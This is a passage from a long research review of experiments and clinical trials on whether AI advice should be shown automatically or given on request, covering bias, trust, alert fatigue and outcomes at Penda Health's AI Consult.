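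That correction needs a variable that affects how often people ask for feedback but doesn't otherwise affect how well they play. The researchers used two: whether the player had already discovered the feature, and how many games other people analysed that day. The first is doubtful because keen players probably discover features sooner. So it remains unclear from the chess data whether looking at losses helps.

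The reluctance to look at losses is also hard to interpret. In one of the models, a similar correction turned it into a slight preference for looking at them, which suggests that much of the raw gap comes from swings in motivation. Perhaps players lose when they are tired and then log off. The raw gap still matters to anyone designing a button, because some of the people using it will be tired.

### An optional chatbot and four biases

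People can notice when they are tired or unsure, but many cognitive biases feel like good sense to the person who has them, so that person may not ask for help. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research consultancy, tested this in August 2025 with adults in the UK and US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) covers 3,793 people, after the researchers dropped the fastest 5% in each group.

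One group had no AI. The optional group could click to chat with "Pip", a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The compulsory group had to send Pip at least one message before answering each question, with "Can you help me with this question?" already typed in the box. The reflective group also had to send a message, but their version of Pip asked questions to make them think instead of giving answers.

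BIT measured each bias by giving random halves of every group slightly different versions of a question. In the sunk-cost question, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard of a better, free room at the library. Half had paid a $300 fee for the hotel, and half had paid a $30 deposit. Neither payment was refundable, so the amount shouldn't affect the choice. Without AI, the share who kept the hotel was 29 percentage points higher after the large payment than after the small one.

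The outcome-bias question was about two routes to an airport. Participants learned that 11% of drivers who took the first route arrived late, compared with 15% for the second. They were then told that they had taken the better route and had either caught or missed their flight, and they chose a route for next time. For the anchoring question, they saw a number presented as random, either 100 or 50,000, and then guessed how many babies are born in the US each day (about 9,900).

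The table gives the gap between the two versions of each question, calculated in part from BIT's regression results. A smaller gap means less bias.

| Bias | No AI | Optional chat | Compulsory chat | Reflective chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost (points) | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias (points) | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring (median guess, births per day) | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
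| Decoy effect (points) | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

Compulsory chat clearly reduced the first three biases. Optional chat produced a statistically significant reduction only in anchoring. This may be because people know they don't know how many babies are born each day, so they look it up, whereas someone who wants to get their money's worth from a hotel room doesn't feel they lack any information.

Testing that explanation requires knowing how many people in the optional group opened the chat on each question, which BIT does not report. BIT warns in its companion report, *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), that this group may not have seen the advice at all. The opening rate can be roughly estimated by assuming that the chat helped those who opened it as much as it helped the compulsory group. Optional chat reduced the sunk-cost effect about half as much as compulsory chat did, which would suggest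 that half the group opened it. It reduced outcome bias about a quarter as much, which would suggest that a quarter did. However, the statistical uncertainty is so large that these results would fit almost any opening rate.

The decoy effect, by contrast, was stronger with compulsory chat. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a more expensive one that included print. Half also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as the full package, which makes the package look like a bargain. The decoy reduced the share choosing the cheap subscription by 10 percentage points without AI and by 30 with compulsory chat. Pip could identify the decoy and explain how it worked, but still recommend the full package as the most logical choice.

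Here people were better off leaving the chat closed. When the chat was optional, Pip's advice helped less on three questions and did less harm on the fourth, as one would expect if some people didn't open it. There is no sign that people were more likely to open it when the advice was good.

### How far to trust the comparison

The summary of BIT's report describes the compulsory group as "shown AI advice by default", but according to the methods, its members had to send a message and wait up to ten seconds for a reply. The experiment therefore compared optional and compulsory requests for advice, and did not test advice that is always shown or that users can hide.

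Many people also gave up before the end. Without AI, 94% finished, compared with 83% with optional chat, 70% with compulsory chat and 65% with reflective chat. Those who finished were, on average, younger and less likely to have a job. Among them, 42% of the group without AI had used a chatbot before, compared with 47% of the compulsory group and 50% of the reflective group, which suggests that people unused to chatbots were more likely to leave when they had to talk to one.

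BIT compared random halves within each group, so people leaving would not by itself create or remove a bias. It would distort the results if those who left were more easily misled, or less willing to follow Pip, than those who stayed. BIT calculated that, under worst-case assumptions, some of the effects could shrink a great deal or reverse. The large differences in anchoring and outcome bias probably reflect some real benefit from reading Pip's answers. The smaller sunk-cost difference is less certain, as is any estimate of how much people lost by having a choice.

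Afterwards, BIT took the AI away and gave everyone two new questions, one with a decoy gym membership and one about going to see a bad film after buying the ticket. The groups did not differ significantly in either bias. Participants who had just read an explanation of sunk costs showed no clear sign of applying it to the cinema ticket, so they would probably have needed to open the chat again. One short chat about a hotel room is little training, though, and people may get better at knowing when to ask over months of use.

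## Does control over the tool make people trust it more, and is that trust warranted?

Optional advice could be worth offering even if it didn't improve accuracy, as long as having some control made people more willing to use a good tool. Arguments like this often confuse three claims: that people like having control, that control makes them trust the tool more, and that the extra trust fits the tool's quality. Someone might like a button that hides the advice because they distrust the tool, and someone who trusts the tool more because it has that button may be making a mistake.

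A hide button doesn't change how accurate the software is. If a clerk already trusted it about as much as it deserved, any extra trust from the button is too much. The extra trust is an improvement only if the clerk trusted the software too little before, or if the clerk chooses well which verdicts to hide, so that clerk and software together make fewer mistakes. The evidence on when people ask for advice gives little reason to expect clerks to choose well.

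### What perfusionists and programmers asked for

There is good evidence that people like having control, at least when they're offered it without having to give anything up. Perfusionists run the machine that takes over from a patient's heart and lungs during cardiac surgery. Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, worked with eight of them on a screen that would recommend actions during an operation. Experts on the research team, not a working AI, wrote the recommendations, using data from past operations.

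The perfusionists liked the idea of software as a "second pair of eyes", but they wanted its recommendations to be optional and unobtrusive. They already watch several monitors and respond to alarms for hours, and they might not have time to answer the software as well. One warned of "a lot of resistance if it's something you have to do". They wanted to be able to hide or dismiss suggestions, as well as get them on request. But the study didn't measure whether these options would change their trust or reliance, and the participants were unpaid volunteers, who may have been keener on AI than their colleagues.

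Programmers have linked control to trust more directly. *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 software developers in the summer of 2022, when coding assistants mostly suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed. Some found this intrusive, and one described having to "fight with Copilot" to remove unwanted suggestions. The researchers then showed 12 other developers animated mock-ups of new controls, including a panel for setting the length and timing of suggestions and sliders for choosing which files the assistant would use.

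One developer said that being able to set a boundary and have the assistant respect it was "the core of building trust", and expected to give the assistant more permission as a result. Another doubted that the sliders were worth the trouble, because managing them would take up some of the time the assistant saved. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend simple defaults and warn against asking people to make too many decisions.

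Some of these controls would change what the assistant produces. For example, the panel could limit it to suggestions that had passed a security check, which would give programmers a good reason to trust those suggestions more. A hide button gives them no such reason, though it might help people learn what a tool is good for. One developer imagined turning everything off and then trying the functions one by one to see which were useful. This could make trust more accurate, whether it rose or fell. All of this comes from people who were looking at slides and could only predict how much they would trust the finished tool.

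### A small say in an algorithm's forecast

The best-known evidence that control makes people use algorithms more comes from research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than they do. In three experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants with a financial incentive to forecast well chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This was true even when they could make only very limited changes.

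Later work suggests the same. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes a replication that used a different prediction task and also tested whether showing people how the model works helps. The results suggest that a tangible sense of control may reduce aversion more than insight into the model does. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), forecasters who can choose the model and its settings may be more satisfied with it and change its output less afterwards.

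Modifying advice and hiding it are very different kinds of control, so we can't conclude that a hide button would also make people use a tool more.

Participants who chose an algorithm they couldn't modify gave up all say in the forecast, which no user of an advisory tool does. A clerk who can't switch the advice off can still overrule any verdict, and so already has more control than a participant who could adjust a forecast slightly. Gaining a little say where they had none may matter a great deal to people, but they won't necessarily care as much about gaining control of the screen when they already have full control of the decision.

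A modified forecast also stays close to the algorithm's original. Suppose an algorithm forecasts 70, and the user, who would have said 40, may move the forecast by up to 5 points. The final answer must lie between 65 and 75. If the true figure is 68, that answer will be off by at most 7 points, compared with 28 if the user hides the forecast and enters 40.

Finally, participants did better because they used the algorithm more, whereas a hide button lets people use it less. The button could bring the same benefit only if it led people to accept a tool they would otherwise have refused. That is quite possible among perfusionists, who might reject a compulsory system but tolerate an optional one. It is less relevant to a clerk whose employer has already installed the software.

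The forecasting experiments also measured reliance rather than trust. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues did ask about trust, and it was no higher with the forcing designs, which included a request button, than with ordinary advice.

### Help by button and help by timer

If control increases trust, people should trust an AI more when they choose each time whether to get its help. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, using Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars around a grid to let a red car out. They randomly assigned 66 people to three groups of 22 and gave each person five puzzles.

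One group got no help. The button group could ask the AI at any moment to make a chosen number of moves. The timer group decided before each puzzle how long they would have to be inactive before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would then make, and they couldn't change these settings during the puzzle. The button and timer groups could both stop the AI while it was moving cars. The timer triggered help automatically, but by a rule the user had set. In both designs, the AI moved the cars itself instead of giving advice.

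Players started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents per AI move. Their bonus was the average amount they had left. The AI was an ordinary search algorithm that always finds the shortest solution from the current position, so its moves were equally good in both groups.

People seemed to feel in control with or without a button. In their written comments, people in both groups valued the control they had. Button users liked choosing how many moves the AI made, and timer users liked choosing when it would "jump in". Some button users wished the AI would step in when they were stuck, while one timer user would have preferred a button. Luo and colleagues conclude from these comments that the two groups felt similarly in control, but they don't report a separate numerical comparison.

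The table shows three of the five ratings of the AI. The last column adjusts for how many times each person used help.

| Average rating out of 7 | Button | Timer | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and reliability | 4.6 | 5.3 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Helpfulness and effectiveness | 4.1 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Quality and sufficiency of help | 3.8 | 4.8 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The paper's abstract presents this as a more positive view of the AI among timer users, but the evidence is weak. None of the raw differences is statistically significant. Adjusting for the amount of help people used is also questionable, because the design they were assigned may have affected that amount. When the analysis adjusted for the money people had left instead, none of the differences was significant. The safest reading is that there is no sign that the button increased trust in the AI, though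 with 22 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Button and timer users also got about equally far and had similar amounts of money left. People without any help made just as much progress and kept more of their money, though the difference in money was statistically significant only against the timer group, and barely (p = 0.049).

Players' trust in the AI did not always match the quality of its advice. The AI couldn't make a bad move, yet several players thought its moves were random or pointless, and one suspected it of choosing wrong moves on purpose. Players in both groups made such complaints, so control over the help did not correct this. They asked for an explanation. They may have been right, however, to doubt that the help was worth its price. Those who used help more often rated the AI more highly, even though help on the whole got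 people no further and left them with less money.

### Writers who could always say no

People can also feel in control of a tool while it changes what they think about. In the *Reactive Writers* experiments (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a short opinion piece on whether social media is good for society. Whenever they paused for about two seconds, an AI suggested a continuation at the cursor, which they could accept, edit or dismiss by typing on. This is close to advice that users can hide, except that another suggestion appeared at the next pause.

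The researchers had instructed the AI to give some writers suggestions favourable to social media and others critical ones. They interviewed 19 writers immediately after the task, replaying each session to help the writers remember what they had been thinking. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment of the same kind, in which 462 people had written without AI.

The writers felt confident that they were in control because they could reject or change any suggestion. One admitted drifting from a neutral position but wasn't worried, since "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". Another pointed to the suggestions they had rejected as evidence that they hadn't been influenced. A third had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, then accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Two writers read the first few suggestions in full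 but later began accepting them without reading to the end.

A rejected suggestion could still influence what a writer wrote. One writer disliked the favourable suggestions and argued against them, and so wrote about the topics the AI had raised. Because the writers never saw what the AI had left out, they could judge each idea it showed them but not the selection.

The same pattern appears in the logs on a larger scale. Addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the critical AI's suggestions and 14.5% of the text people wrote with it. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds of that topic appearing in their essay were about four times as high, and the odds of it appearing in the words they typed themselves were 1.65 times as high.

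These odds probably exaggerate the AI's influence, because the AI based its suggestions on the text so far. Someone already writing about addiction would have seen more suggestions about addiction. The differences between the groups are better evidence, since writers didn't choose which AI they got. Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the favourable AI wrote more about global connections and keeping in touch with family, and those with the critical AI wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Bhat and colleagues still caution that their work is not strictly causal. They also made the AI one-sided and had it interrupt often, so ordinary writing assistants may have a weaker effect.

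The researchers suggest that feeling in control may itself have made people less careful, which is worrying for anyone designing a hide button. A clerk who knows that the AI's verdict is easy to dismiss might read it with less suspicion. But every writer with an AI could reject its suggestions, so the study can't show whether people without that option would have been more careful. It does show that feeling in control is poor evidence that someone hasn't been influenced. A designer therefore can't learn much about how well a hide button protects users by asking them whether it leaves them in charge.

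Bhat and colleagues recommend showing less often any suggestions that could change a writer's topic or opinion, and putting them in a sidebar where writers can consult them deliberately. This would make the suggestions closer to on-request advice.

### Trust in a professional who uses AI

The person affected by a decision often does not control the tool. A patient or student, for example, has to decide how far to trust the judgment of a professional who may or may not have consulted an AI. They might be reassured that the professional decides when to use the AI, or they might prefer that it always be on.

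In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) compared human advisers who worked alone, advisers who called up an AI to check a student's course plan, and advisers whose AI monitored the conversation automatically. Each of 157 participants played a student planning a semester's courses with an adviser, in a scripted series of screenshots and messages. In about half of the sessions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser missed the problem at first. The AI then caught it or, if there was no AI, the adviser found it in a rule book. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, and none could check it independently.

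Seeing the adviser miss something reduced trust in it on every measure, even though the mistake did no lasting harm. When the adviser worked alone, for instance, average trust was 84.6 out of 100 without an error and 63.9 with one. Participants also became less willing to use the adviser again, as the table shows.

| Willingness to use the adviser again (out of 7) | No error | Error, later corrected | Drop |
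|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Adviser calls up the AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI monitors automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The drop looks much smaller with automatic monitoring, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant. The experiment had only about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so an AI may still reduce the drop somewhat. Whether the adviser or the software started the AI had no statistically significant effect. A further analysis of the sessions with AI found moderate evidence that this made no difference to trust in the adviser, the AI or the two as a team.

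Participants trusted the AI about as much when it had caught a mistake as when there had been no mistake to catch. Kim and colleagues suggest that a visible correction shows both that the process can recover from mistakes and that the adviser needed correcting, and that people respond mainly to the second. That response could be rational. Most people expect software to identify valid courses correctly, so they learn little from one correct catch, but they may be surprised to see an expert miss a basic rule. The AI in the experiment was never wrong, so the results don't show whether people would have blamed it for a mistake of its own.

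In medicine, people do seem to care how a professional uses AI. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked members of the public in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when an AI only highlighted features in images of the eye, and 5.00 when the AI suggested a diagnosis. Participants' stated willingness to follow the doctor's advice didn't differ significantly, so the loss of trust might not have changed what they would do.

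The second experiment, with 570 people, varied whether the doctor assessed the images before seeing the AI's output or viewed both together. When the doctor viewed both together, trust was 0.64 points lower with a suggested diagnosis than with highlighting alone. When the doctor assessed the images first, the gap shrank to 0.18 points and was no longer statistically significant. Many participants said they feared a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, and some wanted the doctor to state or record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

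The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed that this fear has some basis. But the people imagining themselves as patients never learned whether the doctor or the AI was right, and they knew the doctor had judged first only because the story said so. A real patient would find that hard to check. An on-request system could record whether the doctor entered a diagnosis before opening the advice, which would give patients a better reason for trust than the button alone.

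## Does having to ask for advice disrupt the work or leave the tool unused?

Advice that appears unasked can interrupt people, while on-request advice adds a step that busy people may skip. Designers who reduce one problem tend to make the other worse. Medicine has the longest record of both, since clinics were testing computerised advice decades before language models existed. Medical researchers call advice "automatic" if it appears without a request. This includes advice that is always shown and advice triggered by an event, such as a warning that pops up when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact.

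### Seventy trials of clinical decision support

The best-known evidence against making people ask for advice comes from *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005), which reviewed 70 randomised trials in real clinical settings. In these trials, 75% of the systems that gave clinicians advice automatically improved practice, compared with none of those that required clinicians to seek it out.

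Most of these systems applied fixed rules. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) describes an early example from a hospital in Indianapolis. Each evening a program checked the records of the next day's patients and printed reminders, which staff attached to the front of the charts. Nobody had to ask for the reminders or click through a pop-up.

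The zero success rate for systems that clinicians had to consult comes from very few systems. According to Roshanov and colleagues, the 2005 review contained 71 comparisons, of which 23 were unsuccessful. If the 48 successes make up 75% of the automatic systems, there were 64 automatic systems, which leaves about seven that clinicians had to consult. Because the comparison is across trials, those seven may also have differed from the rest in other ways, for instance by dealing with harder decisions.

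Kawamoto and colleagues conclude that a system should make advice as easy as possible to receive and act on. But they found that systems requiring clinicians to record a reason for rejecting advice had a success rate 41 percentage points higher than systems that let them ignore it. Making advice harder to get seems to do harm, while making it harder to dismiss seems to help.

### Alert fatigue

Automatic advice looked less important in a larger analysis. Roshanov and colleagues compared 162 randomised trials. In 58% of them, a computerised system improved care or patients' health. Whether the advice appeared automatically did not significantly predict success. They argue that the 2005 review tested too many features (15) on too few failures (23), so some of its findings may be due to chance. By a common rule of thumb, it would have needed 460 trials. Like the 2005 review, though, their analysis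 compares different trials, and a non-significant result doesn't show that automatic advice makes no difference.

The location of the advice mattered more. Systems that put it inside the software for patient records or drug orders had about a third of the odds of success of those that didn't (odds ratio 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.80). Kawamoto and colleagues had found instead that this kind of integration helped. Roshanov and colleagues suggest that the cause is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see many warnings begin to ignore them. They cite estimates that clinicians override as many as 96% of alerts, most often because they are irrelevant, minor or repeated.

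Making an alert harder to override can cause harm. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of a pop-up that warned doctors against combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with a particular antibiotic. Doctors who saw the pop-up abandoned the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% when a pharmacist phoned them instead. The pop-up was very effective by the usual measures, but the researchers stopped the trial because the pop-up had wrongly delayed treatment for four patients.

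Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 trials and found that only 17 of the systems took alert fatigue into account. Those systems raised the share of patients who got the recommended care by 1.7 percentage points more than the others did, but the confidence interval ran from −3.5 to 6.8, so it is unclear whether accounting for alert fatigue helped.

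### Alerts and buttons in the same trial

Two randomised trials each compared automatic advice with the same kind of advice given on request, which avoids the problem of comparing different systems. *Electronic alerts versus on-demand decision support to improve dyslipidemia treatment* (van Wyk, van Wijk and colleagues, 2008) assigned 38 Dutch general practices to automatic alerts, on-request advice or no advice about unhealthy levels of fats in the blood, such as cholesterol. After a year, practices with alerts had screened 65% of the patients who needed screening, compared with 35% for on-request advice and 25% for no advice. They had treated 66% of those who needed treatment, compared with 40% and 36%.

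On-request advice was only slightly better than no advice, and neither advantage was statistically significant. Doctors can easily forget about screening during a visit about something else, and if they do, they have no reason to ask for advice.

In the other trial, it was less clear which approach worked better. Tamblyn, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *A Randomized Trial of the Effectiveness of On-demand versus Computer-triggered Drug Decision*, studied 28 family doctors in Montreal who wrote prescriptions on handheld computers. The software looked for problems such as excessive doses and interactions between drugs. Half the doctors got alerts automatically, while the others had to click "drug review". The table shows the results converted into rates per 1,000 prescribing problems the software identified.

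| Per 1,000 prescribing problems | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor saw the alert | 9 | 103 |
| Doctor revised the prescription | 7 | 12 |
| Doctor saw the alert and changed nothing | 2 | 90 |

Doctors who asked for a review revised the prescription for 76% of the problems they saw, compared with 12% for those who got automatic alerts. This difference may overstate the benefit of on-request advice because the comparison has the same selection problem as the face-matching experiment. Doctors probably asked for a review when they already had doubts about a prescription. Automatic alerts still led to more revisions overall, with about 17 extra alerts for each extra revision. Whether that's worth it depends on how serious the problems were and how much the other alerts annoyed the doctors.

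Neither design reduced the overall number of patients with prescribing problems more than the other, although automatic alerts did reduce cases where a patient was on two drugs that did the same job. The comparison may be slightly biased against the on-request design, because doctors in that group had used the software less in the year before the trial and had been less keen to use it, so they might have requested fewer reviews anyway. But the request rate was so low that this is unlikely to be the only reason. Tamblyn and colleagues cite earlier evidence that even doctors who are confident of spotting relevant prescribing problems identify only 51% of them.

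Doctors in the trial could also choose how severe a problem had to be before the software raised an alert, and could suppress individual alerts they disagreed with, which is a little like having a hide button. Half the doctors with automatic alerts changed the severity setting, compared with about a fifth of those who had to press a button for advice. So people do adjust settings when advice keeps interrupting them. But because both groups had these options, the trial can't show whether they helped.

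### AI Consult as a button

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried both designs with a language model. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's tool, AI Consult, began in February 2024 by giving advice only on request. A clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record, chose what to get feedback on, such as the notes or the treatment plan, and received the model's comments.

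Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used this version in about 60% of visits, which seems closer to its peak than its average. According to *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, clinicians used the button in only 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024. Use rose from 4% to 47% over those eight months, so the 60% may come from the last few months before Penda replaced the button.

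The two papers also explain the unused button differently. Korom and colleagues say that clinicians had to interrupt a visit to ask for feedback. The mixed-methods evaluation, which included interviews and focus groups with staff, warns that people who have to ask for advice may be too confident to do so. A faster button would help a clinician who is short of time, but not one who is wrongly sure of a diagnosis. The rise from 4% to 47% shows that people can start using a neglected button, at least when managers and enthusiastic colleagues encourage them to press it.

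Clinicians who pressed a button to get AI advice often did nothing with it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The AI's treatment guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of the records, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The physicians also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes, so asking for advice evidently didn't make clinicians good at telling which advice to use.

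Penda's own quality team examined 100 randomly chosen cases from the early months and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none would have been less than one in a thousand. The two groups of reviewers probably judged harm by different standards, or the tool may have changed between the reviews.

### AI Consult in the background

In January 2025, Penda introduced a second version that needed no request. Whenever a clinician finished typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moved to another, the model checked the record so far and returned one of three signals:

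- Green: a tick, meaning that it had no concerns.
- Yellow: a bell, which the clinician could open or ignore.
- Red: a pop-up, which the clinician had to view and acknowledge before continuing.

Clinicians could still keep their original decision after a red alert. The yellow bell works much like on-request advice, since clinicians have to click to read it, but they know there is something to read. They don't need to suspect a mistake before they ask, whereas many users of a plain button fail to ask because they don't suspect one.

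It took Penda many attempts to make the checks fit into a visit. At first, the model checked the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert made the model check the note the clinician was still writing, which could set off another red alert, and so on. The model also raised red alerts about gaps in the patient's history that clinicians at Penda didn't normally fill, so the team made it more lenient. Before the team added the green tick, clinicians who saw no warning were slowed down by waiting in case one was coming.

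Penda tested the new version by randomly giving it to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covers 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, which began after the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

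These results compare the second version with no AI Consult, so they don't show that it was better than the button. Korom and colleagues give good reasons to expect an improvement, but Penda changed much more than the way advice appeared. The new version gave the model different instructions, and its users later got intensive coaching. The button might have done better with the same coaching.

The study may also overstate the effect. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded it, and employees of OpenAI and Penda wrote the paper. Roshanov and colleagues found that systems had over four times the odds of success when their developers ran the trial. The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down, and AI Consult encouraged longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care. Better records probably don't explain all of it, since clinicians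 with the tool also prescribed fewer inappropriate medicines.

### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

For the first month, clinicians often ignored the red alerts. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. It could also calculate this rate for the comparison group, because the model checked that group's records without showing clinicians the results. At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference.

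Penda then began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Clinicians skilled with the tool coached their colleagues each week, and managers discussed cases where someone had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care. Penda also told clinicians their left-in-red rates and how these compared with their peers' rates. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Most types of error also fell further.

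| Reduction in errors compared with no tool | First month | Main study period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Coaching and a faster tool probably both contributed to the later improvement, but the study can't separate their effects. Korom and colleagues largely credit the coaching, although Penda also fixed technical problems during that first month. The system had been so slow that feedback often arrived late, and red alerts had not always been visible.

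The left-in-red rate only measures agreement with the AI, so a clinician can lower it by accepting bad advice. In independent ratings, physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits whose last diagnosis check was red, 35% of those left in yellow and 21% of those left in green. This gives some reassurance that the alerts tended to identify real problems. If the alerts had been less accurate, ranking clinicians by their agreement with the AI could easily have increased overreliance.

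Some of the drawbacks remained. Clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it, and the gap was wider in visits with more checks. In a survey, everyone who replied said the tool improved the care they gave, but only 63% of its users replied. Some complained of alert fatigue, extra typing and recommendations that kept changing. One said the tool gave red alerts for injections even after the clinician had noted that the patient couldn't keep any medicine down.

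### A trial that followed the patients

Fewer recorded errors don't necessarily mean healthier patients. In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Agweyu and several of the same researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the second version of AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

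Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, meaning no difference. The adjustment matters because the two groups of clinicians saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

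Reviewers found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes among clinicians with the tool. Decision support has often improved what clinicians do without visibly improving patients' health. In the trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled, decision support raised the share of patients who got the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points. The share who reached a health target, such as healthy blood pressure, rose by a median of 0.3 points.

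A tool can still matter a great deal to a few patients, even if their cases barely change the overall rate of treatment failure. One Nairobi clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her catch signs of an infant's heart defect that she would normally have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

The trial also shows that an interruption can achieve little by itself. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians had to look at red alerts, but they followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel thought that 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. One reason clinicians often rejected good advice may be that the trial, unlike the earlier study, added no incentives to use the tool.

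However, the tool no longer added much time to consultations. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied. Clinicians may have become quicker with the tool, or the two studies may have measured time differently. Either way, triggered advice doesn't have to make visits much longer.

### Clicking on a suspicious spot

Asking for advice can fit very well into the work of reading mammograms. Older computer-aided detection software marks possible tumours on the image so that radiologists don't overlook them, but many of the marks are false alarms. Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, tested a version that hid the marks until a reader clicked on a suspicious region. The software then showed its mark for that region, if it had one, with a score for how suspicious the region looked.

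Hupse and colleagues had nine radiologists and three trainees read 200 sets of mammograms twice, once with each design, and measured how well the readers located cancers while raising few false alarms. The average score rose from 0.57 without help to 0.62 with the clickable marks, a statistically significant improvement. The ordinary marks made no difference. Yee reports in *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* that readers detected 91% of the cancers with clickable marks and 84% with ordinary ones.

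The click itself may not have caused this, because the clickable design also gave readers suspiciousness scores, which the ordinary marks lacked. The readers were also looking at old images in a research study, and may have clicked more willingly than they would at the end of a long day.

Still, several differences could explain why asking worked here and failed in the Dutch practices. A radiologist who wonders about a spot is already looking at it, so clicking on it barely interrupts the work. Readers also saw fewer false alarms because they clicked on only a few regions. Most importantly, Hupse and colleagues designed the software for tumours that radiologists notice but misjudge, and a radiologist who is unsure about a spot knows what to ask. They thought such misjudgements were the main reason masses were missed. The clickable marks would not help with a tumour the radiologist had never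 noticed, just as a button does not help a doctor who has forgotten that a patient needs a cholesterol test.

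## What does a help button do to skill and self-control over time?

Most of the laboratory experiments described so far lasted an hour or less, which is too short to show whether people keep using a switch sensibly once it becomes a habit. The clinical trials ran for months, but they measured prescriptions, errors and patients' health, not how well clinicians could work without the tool. This omission matters because people who get help with a hard case miss the practice of working through it themselves.

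### Twelve weeks with a best-move button

In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani tested a help button on 216 chess club members. The players had all trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. For 12 weeks they practised at home against a chess program set to their level, for $10 plus bonuses of up to $150.

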